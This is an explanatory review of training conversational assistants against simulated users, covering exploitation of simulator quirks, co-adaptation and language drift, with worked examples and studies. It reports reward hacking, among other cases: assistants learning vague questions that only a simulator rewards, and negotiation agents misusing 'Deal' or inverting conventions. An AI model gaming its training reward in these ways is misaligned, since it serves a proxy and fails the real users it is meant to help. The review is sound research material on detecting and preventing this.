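# Training assistants against simulated users: co-adaptation, exploitation and the remedies

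## How an assistant is trained against a simulated user

A user simulator is a program that plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can train or test an AI assistant without a person. One skill they train this way is asking clarifying questions. Someone who types "book me a hotel in Lisbon for Friday" has left out the budget, the number of beds and other details, so the assistant has to guess or ask. The assistant's question-asking policy is the rule it learns for when to ask, what to ask, and when to stop asking and act. An assistant trained with a simulator may learn a policy that works on the simulator but fails with people. Much recent research tries to measure and prevent this failure.

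The assistant and the simulator are now usually both language models. Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. It produces a reply by drawing from these probabilities one word or fragment at a time. The most common simulator is a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a user (a role-playing simulator). Some teams instead train the model further on messages from real users (a human-trained simulator).

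Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action, given everything that has happened so far. For a conversational assistant, the action is a whole reply and the policy is the language model, so improving the policy means changing the model's internal numbers.

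### The training loop

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of the procedure in unusual detail.

1. The training program picks a goal and gives it to the simulator. Suh and colleagues drew their goals from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots: another language model read each conversation and summarised what the person was after. The assistant never receives the summary.
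2. The assistant receives the conversation so far, starting with the user's opening message, and writes its turn, which may be an answer or a question.
3. The simulator writes the user's next message from the conversation and the hidden goal. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the simulator ends the conversation or the exchange reaches a limit. The limit here was five exchanges, enough to cover 91% of the WildChat conversations.
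4. A judge scores the conversation. Two language models, which did have the hidden goal, each gave a mark from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant had served it, and the average of the two marks was the reward.
5. The algorithm updates the policy. It runs several conversations from the same start (five in this case) and compares each reward with the group's average. Replies from the above-average conversations become more probable, and replies from the others less.

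When a task has a right answer, the judge can be much simpler. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, gave a conversation about a maths problem a score of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was not. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) applies the loop to ambiguous queries. The program picks one of a query's possible interpretations and passes it only to the simulator. The assistant may ask a limited number of clarifying questions, answer outright, or give one answer that covers several interpretations. The reward depends on how closely its answer matches the right answer for the hidden interpretation.

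In all these set-ups, the assistant receives no reward at the moment it asks a question. Training reinforces the question later, if the conversations that contained it ended better than those that did not. That depends on how the simulator replied, so everything the assistant learns about asking questions comes through the simulator's answers.

Researchers use simulated users instead of people mostly because training takes so many conversations. One training run by Suh and colleagues took about 300 updates at 320 conversations each, or roughly 100,000 conversations, over three days on eight processors, and they did sixteen such runs. They recruited 283 people to test the finished assistants. To supply a single training run, each of those people would have had to hold some 350 conversations, many with a half-trained assistant that might give bad or unsafe advice.

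Simulated users have advantages beyond speed and safety. In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) define a simulator as software in which interactions have no real consequences. They point out that this makes it possible to run parallel copies, return to an earlier state and try several outcomes of the same action. The fifth step of the loop relies on this, because a real person can't repeat a conversation as if for the first time.

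Training against a simulated user requires a good simulator. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) distinguishes a "digital twin", a close replica in which developers train the policy they will release, from a "vibe simulator", a rough one they use to debug the procedure before throwing the policy away. The essay lists human psychology among the things that are hard to replicate. Developers release the policies they train against user simulators, so these simulators serve as digital twins, but they tend to be only as faithful as vibe simulators and are often just a prompt.

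### Two returns

Return is the total reward a policy collects in a conversation, and since the reward here comes at the end, it equals the final score. Following the notation of Wang and colleagues, write π for the policy and R for the return. Then there are two averages to keep apart:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = \text{average of } R \text{ when } \pi \text{ converses with the simulator}$$

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) = \text{average of } R \text{ when } \pi \text{ converses with people}$$

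$J_{\text{sim}}$ and $J_{\text{real}}$ use the same goals and scoring, and differ only in whether the user's messages come from a simulator or a real person. Training raises $J_{\text{sim}}$ but never measures $J_{\text{real}}$, which is what the people who will use the assistant want to be high.

A simulator that is too easy does not necessarily harm training. If it added the same amount to every policy's score, the best policy in simulation would still be the best with people, and developers would only overestimate how good it was. Such inflation is common. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compares 31 simulators with 451 real users, reports that simulated users create an "easy mode" that raises success rates. Training goes wrong when some policies' scores are inflated more than others', because the algorithm then moves towards the policies with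 the most inflated scores. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between a policy's return in simulation and its return with people. The bound grows with the square of the conversation's length, and it does not identify which policies benefit from the gap.

### The hotel example

A small example shows how the two returns can come to rank policies in opposite order. Its numbers are illustrative; nobody measured them.

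A traveller has four requirements that the assistant does not know about: a step-free entrance, a quiet room, check-in after midnight and a price under €120. The assistant can ask four questions, and its reward is the number of requirements it recovers. A specific question, such as "Do you need step-free access?", recovers 0.8 of a requirement on average from either the simulator or a person. "Anything else I should know?" recovers 1.0 from the simulator, which has the whole list in its prompt and gives the next item. It recovers 0.3 from a person, who may forget a requirement or not realise that a small hotel might lock its doors at eleven.

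Suppose training replaces the specific questions with the general one, one at a time.

| General questions (of four) | $J_{\text{sim}}$ | $J_{\text{real}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

An assistant that asks only specific questions scores 3.2 with both the simulator and people. Each time it replaces one of them with "Anything else I should know?", its score rises by 0.2 with the simulator and falls by 0.5 with people. When it asks only the general question, it scores a perfect 4.0 with the simulator and 1.2 with people. The training curve rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that curve would see steady progress.

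Training could still find the better policy if the simulator didn't match people exactly. If the general question recovered 0.7 from the simulator, more than twice the human figure, specific questions would still score higher in simulation and the algorithm would learn to ask them. The outcome in this example depends on whether that number is above or below 0.8. In practice, though, nobody knows in advance which comparisons will determine what the assistant learns.

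Simulated users that disclose information too readily are a known problem. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, describe a simulated patient that tells the doctor every relevant symptom in its prompt, whereas many real patients hold something back or do not know what matters. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained with a strict simulator that discloses details only in response to specific, relevant questions, because an over-helpful simulator lets the assistant earn reward by asking generic questions.

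### Exploitation and co-adaptation

The simulated traveller never changes, so the reward of 1.0 was available before training began, and the assistant learned how to get it. This is exploitation, which means gaining reward through a quirk of the simulator that real users do not share. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls it "user-simulator hacking". The simulator is usually frozen. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, trains its simulator first and then holds it fixed while the assistant learns. Lin and Tomlin expect reinforcement learning at sufficient scale to find whatever flaws the simulator has, including any odd wording that makes it cooperate when a person would not.

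*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators built from 10,000 recorded rows of a four-legged robot walking, none of which showed a fall. At most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, but the policies trained in those simulators fell in all 80 episodes of the physics test. They also ended up 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than a policy that worked.

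That last figure matters for conversation too, because even a frozen simulator can get worse as the assistant trains against it. Suh and colleagues warn that as an assistant learns, it may steer conversations into topics or situations the simulator's training data did not cover, where the simulated user becomes less realistic and easier to exploit. Inspecting the simulator with the untrained assistant could miss this.

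If the simulator learns as well, the two programs can co-adapt, which means they adjust to each other until they succeed together but not with outsiders. Suppose the simulated traveller starts at the human figure, so that "Anything else I should know?" recovers only 0.3 requirements, and both programs are rewarded for the number of requirements recovered. The simulator learns to answer this general question fully because disclosing more increases its reward, and the assistant learns to ask it more often for the same reason. They can finish at the same 4.0, though the assistant would again score 1.2 with people. In this case, the simulator had no flaw at the outset for anyone to find. The pair may go further and give ordinary words private meanings, which is one form of what researchers call language drift.

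Some simulators fall between these cases because they change during training but aren't trained to maximize a reward of their own. In *EAU*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent read the training logs and revise the simulated user's rules while the assistant was learning, which they call "asymmetric co-adaptation". One logged change made the simulated user volunteer facts more often. A measure of success rose, but the rate at which the assistant asked questions fell from 40% to 26%, and the coding agent reversed the change. A person or program has to monitor for such side effects. Cai and colleagues tested their finished assistants on a different simulator and not on people, so their gains provide little evidence about $J_{\text{real}}$.

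A learning simulator is not always more dangerous than a frozen one. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) found in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* that an assistant trained against a single frozen simulator overfits to the narrow range of replies that simulator usually gives. One remedy they propose is a population of simulators that learn alongside the assistant. The danger seems to depend on whether one simulator's habits can dominate the training.

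### The simulator and the judge

In the hotel example, the judge scores the assistant correctly. It counts the requirements the assistant recovered, and with the simulated traveller the assistant did recover all four. The problem is entirely in the simulated traveller, so a better judge would not fix it.

If a real person played the traveller and the language model doing the scoring gave high scores to long, courteous replies, the assistant could learn to write such replies while recovering nothing. A more realistic simulator would not fix this, because the flaw is in the judge. Lin and Tomlin call a flawed simulator an "environment design problem" and a flawed judge a "reward model problem". The two are easy to confuse because either can produce a rising reward and a disappointing assistant. To separate them, Suh and colleagues varied only the simulator between runs, keeping the judges,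 scoring instructions and starting assistant the same. For one of their later tests, they also added judges not used in training, in case the assistant had learned to please the original ones.

Some designs make the separation harder, because they compute the reward from the simulator's reply. Deng and colleagues score each question by how much more probable the true goal becomes, according to a language model, once the question and its answer are in view:

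$$\text{reward} = \log P(\text{goal} \mid \text{conversation, question, answer}) - \log P(\text{goal} \mid \text{conversation})$$

They divide both terms by the length of the goal's text. The formula is sensible, but it depends on the simulator's answer. If the simulator reveals the goal too readily, even a low-effort question earns a high reward. Conversely, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which uses a similar reward, notes that a reply inconsistent with the hidden intent can reduce or even reverse the reward for a useful question. In a manual check of eight ambiguous cases, a simulator with 7 billion parameters gave replies consistent with the intent in all eight, while one with 3 billion did so in only one. Eight cases are very few, but the assistant trained with the smaller simulator also recognised ambiguous queries markedly less often.

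The same model can both simulate the user and score the assistant's replies. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares rewards from an outside judge with rewards from the simulator's own assessment of each reply. In the second arrangement, a bias toward confident wrong answers, for example, would affect both the conversation and the reward, and swapping the judge while keeping the simulator would no longer be a clean test of either.

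## What happens to language when two agents learn together

If a simulated user learns alongside the assistant, the two can develop a private language. Researchers studied this effect well before language models could play the user, mostly in small games where one program has to pass information to another. These games leave out most of what makes conversation hard, but they are simple enough for researchers to work out exactly what each side has learned and whether an outsider could understand the language.

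### The Lewis signalling game

The simplest of these games is named after the philosopher David Lewis, who described it in 1969. A speaker sees an object and sends a message. A listener sees only the message and must identify the object. If the listener is right, both receive a reward. The messages mean nothing at the start, so the two must settle on meanings as they play.

Suppose there are two objects, a triangle and a square, and two messages, A and B. The pair can use A for the triangle and B for the square, or the other way round. Either convention earns the full reward, and chance events early in training determine which one the pair adopts.

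This is harmless while the messages are arbitrary symbols, but not when they are English. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a version in which the two messages are "push red" and "push blue". The speaker sees a shape that determines which button is correct, and the listener presses a button. The reward depends on the shape and the button but not on the words, so a pair that uses "push red" to mean "press the blue button" scores as well as a pair that uses the words in their English sense.

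They describe each agent with one number. Let $s$ be the probability that the speaker sends the message that is correct in English, and $l$ the probability that the listener presses the button the message names. Training then changes the two numbers at these rates:

$$\text{rate of change of } s = l - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{rate of change of } l = s - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Each agent moves towards English if its partner follows English more than half the time, and away from it otherwise. Jacob and colleagues prove that the pair ends up with the inverted code whenever $s + l$ starts below 1, where $s$ and $l$ are the probabilities that the speaker and listener follow English. For example, if the speaker starts at 0.3 and the listener at 0.6, slightly better than chance, the sum is 0.9 and both fall to zero. The listener then always presses the wrong button by the English meaning, but the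 pair's success rate has risen from 46% to 100% because the speaker has inverted the code too.

Models trained on human text start near 1 for common words, so they are unlikely to swap "red" and "blue" in this way. Phrases whose use is less settled are probably more at risk. The proof also covers only the simplest possible agents, which have one adjustable number each.

### Splitting the loss in two

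A low training loss in a Lewis game could mean that the speaker's messages are clear to anyone, or only that the listener it trained with has learned to interpret them. *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to distinguish the two. In the paper's main version of the game, the listener assigns a probability to every possible object, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct object.

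Write $X$ for the object, $M$ for the message and $\rho(x \mid m)$ for the probability the listener gives to object $x$ on receiving message $m$. For any speaker there is a best possible listener, $\rho^*$, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\rho^*(x \mid m) = \frac{p(x)\,\pi(m \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\pi(m \mid x')}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often object $x$ comes up, and $\pi(m \mid x)$ is the probability that the speaker sends $m$ when it sees $x$. Rita and colleagues prove that the average loss is

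$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{H(X \mid M)}_{\text{information loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)}_{\text{co-adaptation loss}}$$

The information loss is the conditional entropy of the object given the message, the uncertainty that would remain even for the best possible listener. It is zero if every message fits exactly one object. The co-adaptation loss is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the actual listener's probabilities are from those of the best possible listener. It is zero if the two match. Only the speaker can reduce the information loss, by sending less ambiguous messages. Both agents can reduce the co-adaptation loss, the listener by learning the code and the speaker by choosing messages that this particular listener already reads correctly.

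Suppose the speaker in the game with two equally likely objects always sends A for the triangle and B for the square. The messages are unambiguous, so the information loss is zero. A listener that gives the right object a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and all of it is co-adaptation loss.

| Speaker | Probability the listener gives the right object | Information loss | Co-adaptation loss | Total |
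|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different message for each object | 0.9 (trained partner) | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Different message for each object | 0.5 (newcomer) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Different message for each object | 0.1 (reads the messages the other way round) | 0 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Same message for both objects | 0.5 (best possible listener) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

A newcomer who doesn't know the code can only guess, which gives a loss of 0.693, but could reduce the loss to zero by learning the code. The loss is also 0.693 when the speaker sends the same message for both objects, and then no listener can reduce it, because the message carries no information about the object. A listener who firmly but wrongly believes that A means "square" does much worse than the newcomer. People are in this position when an assistant uses English words in a private sense, because they already have meanings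 for those words.

In larger games, calculating the best possible listener takes too much computation, so Rita and colleagues approximate it. They freeze the speaker and its partner, then train a new "probe listener" on the speaker's messages until it stops improving. The probe's loss estimates the information loss, and subtracting it from the original partner's loss gives an estimate of the co-adaptation loss. Each measurement requires a new round of training, so they use the probe only for diagnosis.

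The test game had a million possible objects, each with six attributes that could take ten values. The agents trained on 4,000 of them. The information loss soon fell to nearly zero on both the training objects and new ones, so the messages were unambiguous. But the co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects while it rose on new ones, because the two agents had overfitted to each other.

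To control this, Rita and colleagues replaced the listener with an untrained one after every update of the speaker. They trained each new listener only until its performance on a separate set of objects stopped improving, then updated the speaker again. Generalisation, measured as a fresh listener's accuracy on new objects, rose from 0.58 to 0.95. The messages also became more compositional, meaning that similar objects received similar messages, as in human languages. The correlation between object similarity and message similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.39. Applying ordinary precautions against overfitting to the listener, without replacing it, raised generalisation to at most 0.87. Applying them to the speaker did not help in the same way.

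A speaker shouldn't ignore its listener, because having to make itself understood leads it to develop a more regular language, provided the listener hasn't memorised the training examples. When Rita and colleagues removed the co-adaptation term from the speaker's training, generalisation fell by 15 points.

These results are limited as evidence about people, because the fresh listener is a network of the same design as the old one and trains on thousands of the speaker's messages before the test. A person who opens a hotel-booking assistant gets no such training. In games with photographs, the same treatment improved generalisation, from 0.39 to 0.69 on one set of faces with very little training data, but the gains no longer went along with a more compositional code.

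### When one agent asks and the other answers

In the basic Lewis game, the listener can't ask questions. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, notes that some variants allow them. These variants come closer to clarification, because the agents have to develop questions as well as answers.

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a questioner and an answerer for a world of 64 simple images, one for each combination of four shapes, four colours and four styles. Only the answerer saw the image. The questioner had to report two of its attributes, such as shape and colour, after asking two questions of one symbol each. The questioner could use the symbols X, Y and Z, and the answerer 1, 2, 3 and 4. The agents invented a code in which the questioner used X to ask for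 the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style. After X, the answers 1 to 4 meant purple, green, blue and red. After Y the same numbers stood for shapes, and after Z for styles.

How tidy the language was depended on the size of the vocabulary. In pilot runs where the answerer had 64 or more symbols, it ignored the question and named the whole image with one symbol. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) explored this systematically in the same kind of world. It varied the agents' vocabulary and the answerer's memory, and kept a fifth of the objects out of training.

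| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory of earlier turns | Success on new objects | Code the agents invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | Two answers together name the whole object; the questions hardly matter |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | The first question conveys the whole task; the second answer means nothing without the first |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | One symbol for each attribute, and consistent symbols for its values |

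All the pairs of agents scored 100% on the objects they had trained on. With the large vocabularies, the answers 14 and then 31 meant a red, filled triangle, and so did 40 and then 1. A code that lists symbols for each whole object works perfectly for objects the agents have already met but is useless for a new combination. Three question symbols and twelve answer symbols look like a natural fit for three attributes with four values each, but the agents still found a code that Kottur and colleagues had trouble deciphering. Each symbol kept a steady meaning only after the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and took away its memory.

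A conversation between language models resembles the setting that produced the worst invented code in having a huge vocabulary and a full record of earlier turns. It differs in starting from human language, but one of the shortcuts needs no invented symbols. An answerer can convey all the information it has, whatever the question, much like the over-helpful traveller in the hotel example.

Das and colleagues also ran the game with real photographs and in English. Both agents first learned to imitate human conversations about pictures, then trained together on how well the questioner could identify the hidden image. The questioner moved away from the questions people had asked and towards those the answerer was good at answering. The pair improved more when both learned than when either was frozen, so part of the gain came from adjusting to each other.

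The agents' English remained readable. Das and colleagues showed people a transcript and sixteen images and asked them to guess which image the agents were discussing. People ranked the right image 2.73rd on average, compared with 3.70th for transcripts from agents that had only imitated people. But these people only read finished transcripts, and the test in which people took part in the conversation came out differently.

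In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), people took the questioner's place in 560 games. They needed an average of 6.86 guesses to find the image when the answerer had only been trained to imitate people, and 7.19 when it had also trained with a partner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Teams of two bots, by contrast, improved from 5.6 guesses to 4.7 with joint training.

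The scores of the mixed pairs show that nearly all of the improvement was in the questioner, which may explain this result without co-adaptation having spoiled the answerer for people. With the imitation-trained questioner bot, the answerer's extra training reduced the number of guesses only from 5.6 to 5.3. With the jointly trained questioner, the team needed 4.7 guesses whether or not the answerer had the extra training. No person played with the questioner, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that experiment as future work. For clarifying questions, testing the questioner with people matters more than testing the answerer, because an assistant that asks for clarification is in the questioner's role.

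### Three kinds of language drift

Agents that start out with English can also drift away from it. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues trained agents to negotiate in writing. Two players divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each player values the items differently and can't see the other's values, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations and then practised against a copy of themselves. When both copies learned, their language diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one copy and gave the other a round of imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

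"Divergence" covers several faults. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three, using a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener picks which one was described. The examples below are invented and use the hotel booking, where the assistant is trying to find out whether the traveller needs a step-free entrance.

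| Kind of drift | What goes wrong | What the assistant asks |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The grammar or fluency breaks down | "Need step step free entrance free?" |
| Semantic | The sentence is fluent, but a word has lost its ordinary meaning | "Do you need a quiet entrance?", where "quiet" has come to mean "step-free" |
| Pragmatic | The sentence is fluent and its words keep their meaning, but the partner takes something from it that a person would not | "Will you have luggage?", to which the simulated traveller replies that it needs a step-free entrance and a person replies "one suitcase" |

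In Lazaridou and colleagues' game, a speaker with structural drift kept repeating the word "camping", and a speaker with semantic drift used "tree" for the ground. Software can detect both kinds of drift to some extent. A language model assigns a low probability to a garbled sentence, and a model that is also given the picture assigns a low probability to a false description. Pragmatic drift is harder to detect because it depends on how a person would interpret the message. As a rough measure, Lazaridou and colleagues subtract the success rate with human listeners from the success rate with the trained listener.

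They also showed that pragmatic drift can occur by itself. They restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the picture, so that every message was fluent and true, and let it learn only which caption to choose. As they let training change more parts of the two agents, success with the trained listener rose from 88% to 96%, while success with people fell from 92% to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so people had to guess. The trained listener picked the right picture, perhaps because the two agents had come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or for some difference in brightness that no person would think of.

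A developer who reads conversations between an assistant and its simulated user would notice structural drift at once and probably semantic drift too. The developer could miss pragmatic drift, because "Will you have luggage?" is a reasonable question for a booking assistant.

### What changes when the partner is frozen

In most of these experiments, both agents learn, whereas the simulated user in assistant training is usually a frozen language model. In Jacob and colleagues' two equations, if the listener is frozen at $l = 0.6$, the speaker's number $s$ always changes at a rate of +0.1. The speaker therefore moves towards ordinary English wherever it starts, even from the 0.3 that led to the inverted code when both were learning. A new code can't form with a frozen listener because each side would have to move towards the other's mistakes.

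Now suppose the frozen listener misreads one phrase more often than not, so $l = 0.4$ for that phrase. The rate is then −0.1, and the speaker learns to use the phrase in the wrong sense. Freezing the partner prevents the pair from inventing new meanings, but the assistant can still exploit any odd meanings the partner already has. In Rita and colleagues' terms, the speaker can reduce the co-adaptation loss without the listener's help.

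The codes that Das, Kottur and their colleagues observed are poor guides to training with a frozen simulator. A frozen language model reads the whole conversation, so it might pick up a convention partway through, but it would start the next conversation without it. Pragmatic drift can still happen, because a frozen simulator can respond to a normal sentence in a way people don't.

In Lewis and colleagues' negotiation experiments, this happened with a frozen partner. The scores below are averages out of 10, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

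| Agent | Score with the frozen partner | Score with people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| The same, with planning ahead during the conversation | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agents' score by 1.7 points with the frozen partner but lowered it by 0.4 with people. The agents had learned to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked better on the frozen partner than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing. When the trained agents reached a deal with a person, they scored slightly higher than the imitators (6.4 against 6.2), so their lower score with people came from the negotiations that ended without a deal.

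The agents that also planned ahead, by simulating how the conversation might continue, had another habit that frustrated people, opening a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest this is because these words tend to come at the end of a negotiation in the human data, and the other side rarely bargains further. A model trained on that data would predict that an offer opening with them was likely to succeed. The agents were using ordinary English words for an effect that those words had only on a simulated partner.

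Lazaridou and colleagues also trained four speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. Three of them did better with that listener than with people, by 6, 7 and 12 percentage points, and the fourth did better by only one point. A frozen partner therefore doesn't make pragmatic drift inevitable, and much depends on how the speaker learns.

### Self-play that also helped with people

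The strongest evidence against a pessimistic view of joint training comes from a later study of the same negotiation game. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, play both sides. After every 500 games, they trained the model on the conversations that had scored above average, for up to ten rounds. Both players were the same model, so they changed together, and nothing kept them close to human examples of the game. Given the earlier results, one would expect them to develop a private language.

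They ran a semi-competitive version, where each player earns its own points, and a cooperative one, where each earns the sum of both players' points. They then tested the models in 1,175 games with people. The trained scores are the highest the models reached.

| Version | With itself, before | With itself, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive (maximum 10) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
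| Cooperative (maximum 19) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

These large gains with real people refute any claim that two language models learning together must become useless to outsiders. However, the model learned the fairly basic skill of finishing the game properly and did not become a better negotiator. Untrained GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games, because it made up items, contradicted itself or broke the rules. After training, agreements with people rose from 13% to 77% of semi-competitive games and from 33% to 64% of cooperative ones. In the semi-competitive games with people that ended in a deal, further rounds of training did not raise scores.

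An assistant that already follows instructions well has less of this kind to gain, as Liao and colleagues' data suggest. When they first made the model competent by training it on successful example games, self-play raised its scores with people much less, from 11.0 to 11.7 in the cooperative game and from 4.2 to 5.8 in the semi-competitive one. After one more round, the semi-competitive score with people fell to 3.6, while the self-play score barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6. Without the initial training, the cooperative model's score with people also peaked before the tenth round. Liao and colleagues think ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself. They also suggest that a language model may behave somewhat like a population of partners, because it has learned from the writing of so many people.

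A private code did appear in a third version, in which one player's gain was the other's loss. At the end of each game, both players write down the items they will take, and the deal stands if the two lists together account for every item. The model learned to write down its opponent's items instead of its own. When both players do this, the lists still account for every item, so agreements in self-play became more frequent. But a person playing against the model writes down their own share, so both lists describe the same share. In preliminary tests, about 95% of games with people ended without a deal.

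This is the same inverted convention as in the two-button game, but in a language model that started with ordinary English. Liao and colleagues attribute it to scarce reward. Few of the strictly competitive games ended in a valid deal, so a handful of accidental successes, including some with inverted lists, made up much of the model's next training data. They conclude that self-play is suitable only if the starting model already succeeds reasonably often by the intended means.

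## Choosing and inspecting the simulated user

Even a frozen simulator has its own habits. Developers can look for them before training starts and avoid some by choosing a different kind of simulator.

Lin and Tomlin argue that each gap in a simulated user's behavior leaves a gap in the skills of the assistant trained with it. In one example, a tutor trains with a language model playing a beginner in linear algebra. The simulated student understands any explanation at once, corrects the tutor's mistakes and will even prove a graduate-level theorem. Bad explanations get the same reward as good ones, so training doesn't teach the tutor to explain well. Similarly, an AI doctor that trains with a simulated patient who recites every symptom never learns to draw information out of someone forgetful or embarrassed. In a third example, a simulated shopper wants an espresso machine and accepts the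 first reasonable suggestion, while a real buyer might worry about having to scrub it every week. A shopping assistant trained with this simulator never learns to ask about such worries.

These assistants fail to learn a skill, whereas the assistant in the hotel example lost a skill it already had. Lin and Tomlin support their argument with examples, not a training experiment. They also allow that a simulator may only need to match people in the behaviour that matters for the task. For clarifying questions, that behaviour includes how much users reveal in a reply, which questions prompt them to reveal it, and what they do when they have no answer.

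### Scripted, role-playing and human-trained simulators

The most predictable simulated user is a script. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues use one for maths, logic and gene-regulation puzzles, where the assistant names one unknown variable and an algorithm returns its value. They argue that when a simulated user replies freely, a failure could come from a bad question, an uninformative answer or an answer that doesn't correspond to any fact in the task. With a script, only the question can be at fault. The assistant also can't use clever wording to get the script to reveal more. But it picks variables from a list, so it gets no practice in phrasing a question or interpreting a vague reply.

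Some designs use fixed rules to decide what the simulated user reveals, but hold the conversation in ordinary language. The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reveals a hidden detail when a question matches it, deflects other questions with a stock phrase such as "you decide for me", and never volunteers anything. If one question matches several details, the simulated user reveals them all. An assistant could therefore learn to ask about every topic in a single question, which a person might answer only in part.

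*CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional support, makes the simulated user's disclosure depend on how the assistant behaves. Five hidden gates control what the user reveals. They open when the assistant shows empathy and can close again when it lectures, judges or rushes. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) outlines a similar scheme for a patient, who moves from the main complaint to shameful details as the doctor asks open questions and explains why. Gating disclosure this way rewards tactful questions over blunt ones, which a simple matching rule doesn't do. It also builds in the designers' theory of why people open up, so an assistant that trains with it will learn to satisfy that theory even if the theory is wrong.

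Role-playing simulators are popular because they need only a prompt and can discuss almost anything, but nobody can list their possible replies in advance. A simulator trained on human data is more likely to reproduce real users' brevity and vagueness, but it may be worse at sticking to an assigned goal.

### How freely the user discloses

A simulated user that volunteers information freely keeps conversations short, which suits training in skills other than asking questions. But Deng and colleagues found that when the assistant is learning to ask questions, such a user makes vague ones work too well.

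People do leave out important facts. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from Chinese civil judgments, had 16 students read case files for two minutes and then describe the cases from memory as if consulting a legal assistant. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that decided the outcome, and the other eight included 68.1%, though the two groups' descriptions were similar in length. The study tested memory as well as judgment, but it suggests that people omit facts partly because they don't know which ones matter.

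Developers usually use the prompt to limit what a simulated user reveals. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) sets a separate rule for each kind of task. A user who wants code answers the question but never pastes the full specification, and a user who wants a text written gives only the minimum fact needed. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tells its simulator to reply "That is irrelevant" whenever its background notes don't contain the answer. This keeps the simulator from inventing answers, but it could also discourage the assistant from asking sensible questions. A real user would think about such a question and often answer it.

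A strict prompt does not guarantee that the simulated user will behave strictly. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the prompt told the simulator to give one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions. In an audit of 667 of its answers to one trained assistant, 31% contained two or more hidden details. The simulator rarely strayed from the topic, but the assistant had asked specifically for only 18% of the details it received. It got most of the rest by naming a topic, so it could still obtain details with broad questions.

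### Cooperative, random and adversarial answers

A cooperative user answers truthfully and tries to help, so the reward clearly reflects which questions were useful. Random answers would be poor for training because no question would be better than another, but they are useful as a control. An assistant that scores as well with random replies as with truthful ones isn't using the replies. This can easily happen. On MediQ, a test of medical question-asking, for example, Huang and colleagues report that a 30-billion-parameter model answered 60–70% of cases correctly before asking anything.

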